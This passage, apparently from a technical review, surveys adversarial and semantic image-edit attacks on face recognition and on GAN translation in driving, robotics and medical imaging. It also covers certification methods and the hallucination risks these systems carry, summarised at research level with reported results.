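Here f_correct and f_wrong are the classifier's scores for the correct label and the wrong one. The loss reaches zero once the wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. The paper prints the subtraction in reverse, but its search stops at a loss of zero, which only makes sense in the order used here. In each round, the program traces the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the list a, adjusts the strengths, and generates a new face. It never edits pixels directly, so it is limited to faces the generator can produce.

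Suppose the correct label's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong label by 4 − 3g − 2p, where g is the strength of the glasses edit and p is the paleness of the skin, both between 0 and 1. Glasses alone at full strength cut the lead to 1, and the palest skin alone cuts it to 2, so neither edit alone causes an error. Together they cut it to −1, and the classifier misidentifies the face.

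### Fooling a gender classifier

Joshi and colleagues attacked a gender classifier that correctly classified 99.7% of CelebA test photographs. They edited 500 of these photographs with AttGAN and the older Fader Networks. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after the search and after a simpler attack that tries ten random edits and keeps the most damaging one.

| Attributes the attack could change | After the search | After ten random edits |
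|---|---|---|
| Fader: glasses | 52% | 89% |
| Fader: age | 35% | 96% |
| Fader: nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Fader: three attributes at once | 1–3% | 81–89% |
| AttGAN: glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN: the same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With Fader Networks, changing several attributes did more damage than changing one. Joshi and colleagues also proved a related result for a simple linear classifier. If m is the margin by which it typically separates the two classes, k the number of attributes and ε the limit on the change, its error rate under attack is at most

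exp(−(m − k·c·ε)² / 2σ²)

where c depends on how strongly the classifier responds to the attributes, and σ is the spread of the data. The bound holds while k·c·ε is no larger than m. Each extra attribute uses up some of the margin, much as extra pixels do in an ordinary attack, but there are far fewer attributes than pixels.

The AttGAN results are harder to interpret because, with five attributes, ten random edits lowered the classifier's accuracy far more than the search did. The search must therefore have missed many edits that would have worked, so the 70.4% accuracy overstates the classifier's robustness. Hair colour appears only in these two tests, always with other attributes, so they don't show the effect of changing it alone.

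Joshi and colleagues do not report testing how people would label the edited faces. If AttGAN adds a moustache to a woman's face, "male" may be a reasonable answer rather than an error.

### Impersonating another person

Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019), in *Adversarial Image Translation*, attacked identity recognition. They trained StarGAN to change hair colour, add heavy make-up or add glasses, and added a fourth loss to its usual three:

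L_target = max(highest score of anyone else − score of the target person, κ)

The target is the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Because κ is a small negative number, the loss stops falling once the target's score exceeds all others by a fixed margin. The generator thus learns to make the hair blond, keep the face realistic and cause the recognition system to identify the face as the target. It can edit new photographs without a separate search for each one, but Kakizaki and Yoshida trained a separate generator for each target.

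The recognition systems were built from two public face networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and trained to distinguish either 10 or 100 celebrities. When the attacker had full access to the system, about 90% of attacks succeeded. For edits to glasses, the average success rate was between 83% and 96%, depending on the system, though it was only 50% for one target.

About 30% of the attacks transferred from one network to the other. The success rate rose to between 69% and 89% when the attacker submitted pictures to the target system and trained a copy to imitate its outputs. Kakizaki and Yoshida tried this with only 100 celebrities.

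They also showed each of 100 pairs of original and altered pictures to five crowd workers, and 76.6% of the answers were that both pictures showed the same person. The study doesn't report how often workers would recognise the same person in two unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how many of the other answers were due to the attack.

These systems were easier to fool than a typical identity check. They matched every face to one of 10 or 100 names and apparently had no option to label a face as unknown. A passport check compares the face with one person's photograph and can reject the face if it doesn't match.

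The blond hair or the glasses probably don't explain most of the attack's success either. Ordinary StarGAN edits, made without the fourth loss, lowered the accuracy of the 10-person systems from 97% to 85% and from 100% to 93%. With 100 people, accuracy fell from about 95% to about 74%. These drops are noticeable, but far from a 90% chance of being taken for a chosen person. The fourth loss must have added something else, perhaps a subtle change to the features or a faint pattern like the one He and colleagues suspected in AttGAN. Kakizaki and Yoshida didn't test which it was.

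### Ordinary edits and current systems

Newer recognition systems mostly withstand ordinary changes of hair colour and eyewear. *CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in June 2026) tested two commercial services and four open-source models on 11,821 pairs of synthetic faces. The two faces in each pair differ in one of 20 attributes, and the pairs cover eight combinations of sex and ethnicity. GAN and diffusion editors made the changes, which were not designed to fool a recognition system. For 95% of the 1,583 pairs covered by a survey, most respondents agreed that both faces showed the same person.

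The table shows how often a system failed to match the two faces, as a range across the eight groups. Ramesh and colleagues set each system's threshold so that only one in a thousand pairs of different people would match.

| Change | AWS Rekognition | AdaFace (2022) | FaceNet (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy make-up | 0–3% | 0–4% | 0–15% |
| Baldness | 0–4% | 0–4% | 32–79% |
| Sunglasses | 0–29% | 1–48% | 19–76% |
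| Face mask | 0–19% | 4–53% | 31–80% |

Changing hair colour caused few or no failures, even in FaceNet, and the commercial and newer open-source systems mostly handled ordinary glasses. Sunglasses are harder because they hide the eyes. Rekognition failed on 24% of East Asian men and 29% of East Asian women wearing them, but on at most 4% of any other group. An average over all users would not show this difference.

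Ramesh and colleagues credit the improvement to better designs and larger training sets. Their ArcFace model, which is smaller than AdaFace, was the most sensitive of the six, so being newer than FaceNet doesn't necessarily make a system robust.

### Edits designed to fool the system

Deliberately chosen edits do more damage. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, searched StyleGAN's internal codes for changes in pose, age, gender, smile and glasses. They gave each attribute its own limit, εᵢ, and restricted the combined change δ:

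Σ (δᵢ / εᵢ)² ≤ 1

An edit that changes the glasses attribute by half its limit uses a quarter of this budget, leaving the rest for other attributes. The researchers set the limits by their own judgement of when a face stopped looking like the same person.

With 100,000 synthetic people on file, ArcFace identified 84.9% of the attacked faces, and two versions of FaceNet identified 76.9% and 71.0%. Relative to the limits, all three models were most sensitive to glasses and least sensitive to smile and gender. Accuracy fell from around 85% with 5,000 people on file to around 70% with a million, because a larger file contains more lookalikes. A phone that only has to recognise its owner is therefore less vulnerable than a system that searches a national database.

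The most recent test is by Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*. Their attack, BoundStyle, searches StyleGAN3's codes and is not limited to named attributes. It tends to change apparent age, lighting, pose and face width. They tested seven recognition models on 372 pairs of real photographs from LFW and VGG-Face, and asked 181 volunteers to judge similar pairs. The table gives the share of pairs correctly matched, averaged over the models.

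| Strength of the edit | Models, LFW | Models, VGG-Face | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | about 85% |
| Weak | 93% | 81% | 65% |
| Medium | 74% | 60% | 48% |
| Strong | 46% | 37% | 33% |

(The volunteers' score for unedited pictures also includes pairs of different people.)

The models' accuracy fell steeply but stayed above the volunteers' at every edit strength. After a strong edit, the volunteers judged two thirds of the time that the pictures showed different people, so a system that gives the same answer may not be making a mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe the strong edits as stress tests rather than realistic attacks. The weak edits are better evidence of a flaw in the models, though even these confused many people.

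Shapira and colleagues also found that an attack can look semantic while relying partly on invisible noise. DiffPrivate, which edits faces with a diffusion model, fooled the recognition models more often than BoundStyle at full strength. But simple filters, such as JPEG compression, restored up to 31.5 percentage points of accuracy against DiffPrivate, compared with at most 6 against BoundStyle. A filter that removes fine patterns shouldn't undo a visible change of age or pose, so DiffPrivate's success must depend partly on those patterns. This makes it more plausible that the 2019 StarGAN attack also relied partly on fine patterns.

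BoundStyle's edits also transferred well between models, but they only had to stop a system from recognising someone, which is easier than impersonating a chosen person. *Adv-TGD* (2026) reports that consistently high success across different recognition models is still hard to achieve. Research has also moved from GANs towards diffusion models, partly because, as *DiffAttack* (2026) notes, GAN-based attacks typically need retraining for each new target.

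The older findings therefore hold only in part. Carefully chosen edits can still stop current systems from recognising a face, but changing the hair colour or adding ordinary glasses is rarely enough. None of these newer studies repeats the StarGAN impersonation attack on a current commercial system, so its 90% success rate is not a reliable estimate for such systems.

### Files and cameras

All of these tests were digital: the altered image file went straight to the recognition system. This is realistic when someone uploads a photograph to a website, but not when they stand in front of a camera. A person can dye their hair, but can't reproduce the exact colour values the generator produced, and the camera, lighting and angle change the picture further. Shapira and colleagues leave physical tests out of scope, and suggest that digital results are an upper limit on what similar physical changes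 could achieve.

Kakizaki and Yoshida cite an earlier attack by Sharif and colleagues that used glasses with specially computed colours. The attack's success depends on the pattern on the frames, so it is not evidence that ordinary glasses, real or drawn by StarGAN, would also fool a recognition system.

### Training against edited faces

Shapira and colleagues trained recognition models on faces edited with a fast version of BoundStyle, and on faces that also had small pixel perturbations. On LFW, this raised a ResNet model's accuracy against medium edits from 70.8% to 84.3% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary photographs. On VGG-Face, it raised accuracy against strong edits only from 34.6% to 35.3%.

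Some people use such edits to stop recognition systems from matching their photographs to their names, and this training weakens that protection. It also doesn't guarantee the operator that the system will resist every such edit, because a better search might find one that these attacks missed.

### Proving that an edit is harmless

To rule out errors across a whole range of edits, the operator needs a certificate. Most certificates, like the Lipschitz bounds described earlier, cover only small pixel changes, so they are of little use here. The largest certificate Kakizaki and Yoshida computed for their own systems covered a typical change of less than two grey levels per colour value, and making someone blond changes the picture far more than that.

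Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, instead certify a path between two versions of a face. Their verifier, GenProve, starts with the generator's internal codes for the two versions, e₁ and e₂, and considers every point on the line between them:

e = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁),  with α from 0 to 1

If the generator turns e₁ into a face without a moustache and e₂ into the same face with one, it turns the points between them into faces with a partial moustache. The verifier has to cover all of these points, because there are infinitely many and testing a thousand could miss a failure.

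Drawing a simple boundary around all these pictures doesn't work well. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) explain in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, an earlier version of the work, that many existing methods use a convex region, which must include the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end pictures. For two positions of a head, this average looks like a double exposure. The classifier may misclassify it, and the proof then fails because of a picture the generator would never produce.

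GenProve follows the path itself through the generator and then the classifier. In a piecewise linear network, a straight path bends only where it crosses between linear regions, so GenProve splits the path at each bend and tracks each straight piece separately.

Suppose the classifier's score along the path is

s = 1 − 4 · max(0, α − 0.5)

and its answer stays correct while s is above zero. The score is 1 for the first half of the path, then falls steadily to −1. It crosses zero at α = 0.75, so the answer is correct on exactly 75% of the path.

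A real network can cut the line into so many pieces that the computer runs out of memory. To avoid this, GenProve replaces some groups of short neighbouring pieces with a box, which records only the lowest and highest value in each direction. This makes the result less precise. If GenProve did this to the second half of the example, it could establish only that the score there lies between −1 and 1, and so that the answer is correct on between 50% and 100% of the path.

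The 2020 version tested a network that detects 40 attributes in CelebA faces. For one face, it proved that adding a moustache left 30 of the 40 answers, including "bald" and "young", unchanged along the entire path from the original image to the edited one. The "no beard" answer stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. These results apply to attribute detection, not identity recognition.

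### GCert and identity matching

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, object that a line between two faces may change more than the intended attribute. For example, a path that turns the head might also change the person's apparent gender. Their method, GCert, therefore requires the generator to have two properties, independence and continuity. Independence means that moving in one direction changes only one attribute. GCert looks for such directions by analysing how small changes in the code affect the picture. Continuity means that the picture changes gradually along the path, which GCert encourages with an extra loss during training.

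Yuan and colleagues applied GCert to a network that predicts whether two photographs show the same person. They edited one picture in each of 100 pairs of small CelebA pictures and computed bounds on the share of the edit path where the network's prediction stayed the same.

| Edit | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the head | 97.6% | 100% |
| Changing hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Changing nose size | 90.3% | 95.2% |
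| Opening or closing the eyes, or adding glasses | 60.3% | 69.7% |

The order fits the other evidence that face recognition depends more on the eyes than on the hair. But a pair is safe only if the answer stays the same along its whole path, because an attacker needs only one point where it changes. The 95.0% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of people are safe from an attack with hair dye. If every pair had a failure on 5% of its path, an attacker who could choose the exact shade would succeed every time.

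Pérez and colleagues used a statistical certificate instead. It applies to a modified system that averages the recognition model's answers over many random variations in pose, age, glasses and the other attributes. Few faces received a certificate covering the range of edits that the researchers considered identity-preserving. They conclude that stronger attacks could fool the models, but a missing certificate doesn't prove this, because the method can fail to certify a safe face.

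### Why the guarantee depends on the generator

A certificate from GenProve or GCert covers one starting picture, one classifier and one path. It holds for every picture the generator produces along that path, but not for a different face or an invisible perturbation added after the edit.

The proof also relies on the generator's pictures without checking them. If the generator draws only thin frames, the certificate for "glasses" doesn't cover thick ones. If it changes the person's nose while adding glasses, the classifier may be right to change its answer, but the verifier will still treat the new answer as an error. The starting image is also the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, which may differ slightly from the original.

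An attacker can use a different generator from GCert's. Yuan and colleagues state that GCert can't certify kinds of edits missing from its generator's training data. They suggest adding examples of any edit that worries the user, and found that a few dozen pictures were enough to add a new kind of edit. That helps with sunglasses or a new hairstyle, but only if someone anticipates the edit before an attacker uses it.

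## What can go wrong when translated images guide a vehicle or robot?

A translation model that leaves a pedestrian out of a street scene can cause harm in several ways. A detector trained on the image may learn to overlook people, and engineers who use the image to test a car may approve unsafe software. If the car steers by the translated image, the error can affect its next movement.

### Training data, simulators and live cameras

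Engineers use translation to make training data because recorded drives contain too little bad weather. Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, added weather to driving pictures with a diffusion model that follows written instructions. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) describes a GAN that adds dirt to camera images and produces a mask showing where the dirt is. A translated picture may no longer match its label. If the model paints over a cyclist and the "cyclist" label remains, the detector learns from a wrong example. Engineers have a chance to find such errors before anyone drives the car.

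*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented deployment, in which 23 robots sorted waste in three office buildings. The robots learned partly in simulation, where RetinaGAN, a modified CycleGAN, made the simulated camera images look real. While sorting, they used untranslated camera images, so translation errors could affect them only through what they had learned in simulation. They also trained on thousands of hours of real experience, which may have corrected some of these errors.

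Translation can also make a simulator more realistic for testing. A bad translation may then hide a weakness in the software or make good software fail. Quality control can be informal. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), for example, chose its CycleGAN by visual quality and treated the good driving of its lane-keeping software as implicit validation.

A bad translation can affect driving most directly when a converter sits between the camera and the driving software. *Adversarial Scene Reconstruction and Object Detection System for Assisting Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) turns rainy night scenes into daylight before detecting objects. Other systems make real camera images resemble the simulator in which the software learned to drive, which *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective* (2019) calls "real-to-sim". In these setups, the car acts on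 the converted image without anyone inspecting it first. These are research systems, and neither paper shows that production cars use such converters.

### One pattern for every street scene

Repeated-step attacks disrupted every street scene Ruiz and colleagues tested with pix2pixHD. Wang, Cho and Yoon (2020) studied a wider range of changes in *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations*. They tested pix2pix on Cityscapes label maps, and CycleGAN on Cityscapes and on pictures of horses and zebras.

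They began with a universal perturbation, Ξ, which they computed mainly by attacking an ordinary image classifier, C:

P(C(x + Ξ) ≠ C(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,  with ‖Ξ‖ₚ ≤ ξ

With δ = 0.2, the pattern has to change the classifier's output on at least 80% of pictures. ξ limits the pattern's size, and p sets how that size is measured. Wang and colleagues describe their approach as mainly black-box, but their formulas also use the discriminator's output on the translated picture, which an outsider wouldn't normally have.

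Without an attack, the perceptual distance between pix2pix's street scenes and the real photographs was 0.32. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 10, presumably 10 grey levels, the distance rose to 0.41, and the model drew cars and pedestrians wrongly. Limits of 200 to 2,000 gave distances between 0.42 and 0.51, with no steady increase. On horses and zebras, the damage peaked at a limit of 500, which Wang and colleagues call a threshold. But if the pixel values run from 0 to 255, a limit of 500 doesn't restrict the perturbation at all, so it is little help in judging how large a perturbation has to be.

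### Small shifts and a 2° rotation

Their next attack moves pixels instead of changing their values directly. Each pixel of the new picture takes its value from a slightly different position (u, v) in the old one, which usually lies between four pixels:

new value = Σ Iʲ · (1 − |u − uʲ|) · (1 − |v − vʲ|)

Here Iʲ is the value of neighbour j, and uʲ and vʲ give its position. A point a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 100 to one with value 200 gets the value 125. The search also penalises differences in how neighbouring pixels move, which keeps the distortion smooth.

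Wang and colleagues measured the damage with the same labelling test that Isola and colleagues had used. The table shows the share of pixels that the labelling program, a segmentation network, got right. The last column shows the results of a separate test, in which they shifted pixels in the training photographs and left the label maps unchanged.

| Shift setting | Shifted label maps | Shifted training photographs |
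|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% |
| 1 | 37% | 32% |
| 2 | 35% | 27% |
| 3 | 30% | 23% |
| 4 | 30% | 22% |

The smallest setting, presumably a shift of about one pixel, caused most of the damage. This may be partly because the inputs are label maps. Blending the colour for "road" with the colour for "car" produces a colour that stands for neither and may stand for something else. A program could undo the blending and remove a faint universal pattern by replacing each colour with the nearest valid one, but Wang and colleagues don't report trying that. This method wouldn't work on ordinary photographs, which have no fixed list of valid colours.

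CycleGAN was also vulnerable to pixel shifts. At settings of 1 and 2, horses that should have become zebras remained horses.

The last attack rotates, scales or moves the whole picture:

u′ = sₓ(u cos θ − v sin θ) + Δu

v′ = sᵧ(u sin θ + v cos θ) + Δv

The angle is θ, the two scale factors are sₓ and sᵧ, and Δu and Δv are the picture's horizontal and vertical shifts. Wang and colleagues tried angles up to 3.5° in half-degree steps, scales of 0.85 and 0.95, and shifts of 10 or 20 pixels. In one street scene, shrinking the label map to 95% made people and vehicles disappear from the output.

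In another example, after a 2° rotation, CycleGAN left a zebra as a zebra instead of turning it into a horse. On a picture 256 pixels wide, such a rotation shifts the edges by only 4 or 5 pixels. But the paper says that the rotated pictures showed horses, so it is unclear whether the zebra or the target horse pictures were rotated. The paper also gives no scores for different angles, so the example doesn't establish 2° as the threshold for failure.

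Rotation and scaling left blank areas at the edges, which Wang and colleagues filled with black. The networks had presumably seen few such borders in training, which could explain some of the failures. The geometric tests still matter for safety because a loose camera mount can tilt a picture without any attacker. By contrast, an attacker has to get a universal pattern into the image, and someone who can already alter a car's camera feed may have simpler ways to cause a crash.

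### Perturbing the training targets

Wang and colleagues also perturbed the photographs that pix2pix learns to imitate, then tested the trained model on clean label maps. In most of their tests, this did more damage than perturbing the label maps at the same setting. With the universal pattern and a limit of 10, the perceptual distance from real photographs was 0.54, compared with 0.41 for perturbed label maps.

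This works because of pix2pix's own losses. The discriminator learns to accept altered photographs as real, and the pixel loss pulls the generator's output towards them. Part of the higher score therefore comes from the model successfully learning from bad examples. Unlike a backdoor, this damage needs no trigger and appears on ordinary inputs, so routine testing is more likely to reveal it.

### From a damaged picture to a missed pedestrian

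The segmentation test measures more than picture quality, but a mislabelled pixel doesn't necessarily cause a wrong steering command. Driving software might ignore a distorted building, but it might brake too late for a pedestrian missing from an otherwise perfect picture.

In *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked six rain-removal networks with 20 steps of PGD, then passed the networks' outputs to programs that segment street scenes and detect pedestrians. One version of the attack maximised the squared pixel error and another the perceptual distance. The table shows averages over attack budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels for MPRNet, the most robust of the six in these tasks, and for a hardened network that Yu and colleagues built from it. Higher scores are better for segmentation and detection.

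| Network and target of the attack | Typical pixel error, grey levels | Segmentation score | Pedestrian detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet, squared error | 59 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| MPRNet, perceptual distance | 25 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Hardened, squared error | 18 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Hardened, perceptual distance | 13 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

On MPRNet, the perceptual attack caused less than half the pixel error but did more harm to segmentation, so picture quality can be a misleading measure of danger. Pedestrian detection held up better than segmentation, though an average can hide a single serious failure. In one example, a perturbation near a cyclist made the segmentation program label the cyclist as ground.

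The hardened network's main advantage comes from a loss that penalises any difference between its outputs for clean and attacked pictures. Hardening made rain removal slightly worse without an attack, lowering the SSIM to the rain-free picture from 0.98 to 0.94. These are ordinary restoration networks rather than GANs, but they sit between camera and detector, as a GAN would.

Small errors can grow as they pass from one network to the next. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly two networks respond to small changes in haze. The haze-removal network had a sensitivity of 1 to 3.5, and the object detector that used its output was nearly ten times as sensitive. These effects can multiply, as they can across the layers of a single network. In their tests, a slight change in haze shifted nearly half of the detector's internal features. They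 were not studying deliberate attacks. To reduce the instability, they trained a single network on both tasks instead of running two networks in sequence.

Recent studies of attacks on haze removal mostly measure only picture quality. *Quaternion-Hadamard Network* (2025) reports that ten attack steps with a perturbation budget of 5 raised one network's typical error from about 9 grey levels to 72, and that the paper's filter reduced it to 11. For rain removal, the paper found that light attacks had little effect, while Yu and colleagues saw heavy damage even at one grey level. The number of attack steps may explain the difference. *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025) proposes retraining existing networks to resist adversarial noise, and notes that attacks and defences for image-to-image networks have received less attention than those for simpler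 tasks. Night-to-day conversion seems to have received even less. Wang and colleagues suggest that their pixel shifts might disrupt it, but they didn't test this.

### Steering and grasping

Few experiments test how translated images affect a vehicle's or robot's actions. Seferian and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain*, trained a rain-removal network in CARLA, a driving simulator, and fed its output images to software that predicts the steering-wheel angle. The average error was 0.36° in clear weather, 1.20° in heavy rain and 0.51° after rain removal. Rain removal therefore helped, at least on a highway with gentle curves and no other moving vehicles. The network also left out or distorted parts of skyscrapers. A steering test of this kind would hardly detect such mistakes, and it wouldn't detect a missing pedestrian either, because there were none to avoid.

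With robots, researchers have measured how the choice of translator affects real movements. Ho, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *RetinaGAN*, warn that a GAN can remove information that a task needs. RetinaGAN therefore runs an object detector on the picture before and after translation, and penalises differences in the objects' positions and types:

L = L_box(box(x), box(G(x))) + L_class(class(x), class(G(x)))

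In the RetinaGAN paper, a robot trained in simulation tried to pick up real cups, cans and bottles. It succeeded in 19% of attempts without image translation, 68% with CycleGAN and 80% with RetinaGAN. Each figure comes from only 90 attempts, so chance may account for some of the gap between the two GANs, but the gain from translation is much too large to be due to chance.

### Attacks on generated driving scenes

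The closest recent attack on simulation-to-reality translation targets diffusion models. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2, which generate driving videos from detailed road maps and boxes marking other vehicles' positions. Pix2pix similarly generates images from label maps. With full access to the models, Guo and colleagues perturbed the internal representations of the maps and boxes. The videos still looked plausible, but a green light could turn red or a vehicle could vanish.

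They then added 800 frames from attacked videos to a detector's training data. The detector's precision score was 30.2 without generated pictures. Clean pictures from DriveDreamer raised it to 30.9, while attacked ones lowered it to 29.8. For software that plans a path over the next three seconds, the average error rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres and the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.19%. Chance could explain part of these small changes. The planning test was also "open-loop", meaning the planned path didn't affect what the software saw next. On a road, one bad turn changes the next picture, and errors can build up.

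### What a safety case would need

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The safety case for a live converter should first show that the car needs one. *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) reports that cleaning pictures before detection generally works less well than training the detector on bad-weather pictures. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a similar comparison, in which restored pictures didn't necessarily give the best detection. *DarkDriving* (2026) reports that only one enhancement method improved a standard detector's results at night. Leaving the converter out also removes a target for attackers.

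A car that keeps the converter needs a way to fall back on the raw camera image, and a detector that can use it. In the *DarkDriving* tests, a general-purpose detector scored 0.316 on raw night images, while one tuned on daytime images scored 0.166. Switching off the converter could therefore make a car less safe if its detector was trained only on daytime images.

The car could also run its detector on both the raw and the converted picture, and slow down if a pedestrian appears in only one of them. This check would apply RetinaGAN's training rule during driving. But a night-to-day converter is supposed to reveal things that are hard to see in the raw picture, so some disagreement is normal, and too strict a rule would make the car brake constantly. An attacker who knows about the check could also look for a perturbation that hides the pedestrian from the detector in both pictures.

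General measures of picture quality are a poor substitute for such a check. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) used pix2pix and CycleGAN to make simulated scenes look real, then compared quality scores with errors in vehicle detection and lane keeping. For pix2pix, images closer to the real photograph pixel by pixel tended to produce larger detection errors. A score based only on whether the vehicles were in the right places predicted those errors better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.57. A general-purpose AI model may also miss the problem. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, people with driving experience judged 55% of the targeted attacks on DriveDreamer2 successful, while GPT-5 recognised only 30%.

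The tests also have to include the whole chain, from camera to movement, with an attacker who knows about the converter and the checks. *AD²* (2026) notes that research on attacks against self-driving systems still rarely lets the car's actions affect what it sees next. In the paper's own tests in the CARLA simulator, where they did, perturbing only some of the camera frames made the driving significantly worse. The paper also presents a detector for these attacks and suggests switching to a backup controller when the detector raises an alarm, but it doesn't test the switch or an attacker who knows about the detector.

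Engineers still have to test the complete system on a physical vehicle, because simulation can't supply all of this evidence. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared virtual and physical tests of self-driving software and found that steering predictions matched well but the resulting driving behaviour did not. Only certain types of failure in the simulator also occurred in the real world.

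## What can go wrong when a GAN produces or alters medical images?

In medicine, translation models compute images that would otherwise require another scan, more time or a chemical stain. These images can look convincing but misrepresent the patient. A GAN may add or remove a tumour simply because of its training data. An attacker may also perturb a network's input or use a GAN to forge a scan.

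### Synthetic CT, faster MRI and computed stains

Radiotherapy planners need to know how strongly each part of the body absorbs radiation. Computed tomography (CT) measures this with X-rays. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows soft tissue more clearly and uses no ionising radiation, but it lacks the density information in a CT scan, as *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images* (2025) explains. A translation model can estimate a "synthetic CT" from the MRI scan, so the patient doesn't need a separate CT scan. *A Systematic Benchmark of GAN Architectures for MRI-to-CT Synthesis* (2026) describes GANs as the predominant approach.

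Images generated by a GAN can be accurate on average. *Dosimetric evaluations using cycle-consistent generative adversarial network synthetic CT* (2025) analysed 86 patient scans and found that a CycleGAN had a median error of 49.2 Hounsfield units (air is about −1,000 and water is 0). The dose to the treated region differed by less than 0.5 gray on average, but a small average difference does not rule out a serious local error.

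Some models are designed to generate anatomy that is missing from a scan. MRI scans for radiotherapy often cut off the edges of the body, and the review of CT methods describes a GAN that fills in the missing back of the skull. A plausible skull may be good enough for calculating a radiation dose, but it can't show whether the patient has a fracture in the missing part.

MRI scanners also save time by taking only some of the possible measurements, from which software reconstructs the picture. A complete set would take several hours instead of a few minutes, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026).

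In pathology, laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with chemicals to make cells visible under a microscope. "Virtual staining" computes the stained image from an image of unstained tissue, often with a conditional GAN, as *Digital staining facilitates biomedical microscopy* (2023) describes. Other models turn one stain into another. In *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining*, Cardoso and Oliveira (2025) computed a stain for HER2, a protein that doctors test for in breast cancer, and found that the adversarial loss was crucial to image quality. The same loss can lead a model to add details that are not in the tissue.

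### How training data can add or remove a tumour

A discriminator rewards outputs that resemble the target training set, regardless of what the patient's scan shows. Suppose half of the input brain scans show a tumour, but 80% of the target scans do. To match the target set, 80 of every 100 outputs must show a tumour. Even if the generator keeps all 50 real tumours, it must add a false one to 30 of the 50 healthy brains.

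Cycle consistency doesn't reliably prevent a GAN from removing features such as tumours. Chu and colleagues showed that CycleGAN can hide an aerial photograph's details in the map it generates, then use them to reconstruct the photograph. It could similarly remove a tumour from the visible image but keep a faint trace from which to restore it.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested the effect on synthetic brain scans. Their models translated FLAIR images into T1 images, which are another type of MRI with different contrast. They used 1,700 slices, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 slices for testing.

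They compared a CycleGAN, a conditional GAN and a plain network trained only on pixel differences, training each one 11 times as the share of target images with tumours ranged from 0% to 100%. The CycleGAN's source set stayed half healthy. The other two methods need matching pairs, so the share of tumour images changed in both sets. A separate classifier, which classified 80% of the test slices correctly, then judged whether each translated image showed a tumour.

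As the share of tumour images in the target set rose, a larger share of CycleGAN's output was classified as showing a tumour. When the target set contained only healthy brains, the model removed tumours, and when it contained only brains with tumours, the model added them to healthy ones. Classifications of the conditional GAN's output were more stable, but its pixel error still varied with the mix of training images, and the tumours in its example images grew as the share of tumour images increased.

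The plain network was the least affected. It failed mainly when its training data contained no tumours, so removing the discriminator doesn't protect a patient whose disease is missing from that data. When trained only on slices with tumours, it still translated healthy brains correctly, probably because those slices also contain healthy tissue.

This is strong evidence that unbalanced data can make a CycleGAN change a diagnosis, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. The most extreme training sets were deliberately unrealistic, and only the CycleGAN had to translate between sets with different shares of tumours. The conditional GAN also lacked the pixel loss that pix2pix normally uses. In their slides, Cohen and colleagues add that the data had tumours inserted into healthy brains, whereas in real patients the disease affects the whole brain. They recommend that doctors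 not interpret translated images directly, but don't object to training other networks on them.

Removing lesions from images can also help detect them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *An Adversarial Learning Approach to Medical Image Synthesis for Lesion Detection*, trained a GAN to replace lesions with healthy-looking tissue, so that comparing the input with the output would reveal the lesion. During training, they penalised any change outside the marked lesion, because a standard CycleGAN also altered healthy tissue. This safeguard requires someone to mark the lesions in the training data.

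### Checking for invented features

Invented features, or hallucinations, can be hard to recognise. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration show a CT scan that a GAN enlarged fourfold. The GAN turned one loop of bowel into two and added a structure resembling plaque. Neither error was obvious until the researchers compared the picture with the original full-resolution scan.

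Their method, sFRC, makes this comparison one small patch at a time, so that a good picture elsewhere can't hide a local error. It splits each patch into coarse and fine waves and measures how well the waves match at each level of detail, q:

FRC(q) = Σ f₁f₂* / √(Σ|f₁|² · Σ|f₂|²)

Here f₁ and f₂ describe the waves in the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums cover all waves at that level. The result is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated patterns. Very fine waves rarely match because they are mostly noise, so the program finds the level at which the patches stop matching and flags the patch if that level is too coarse. The method is useful for testing a model before a hospital adopts it, but it can't check a new patient's picture if no reference scan exists.

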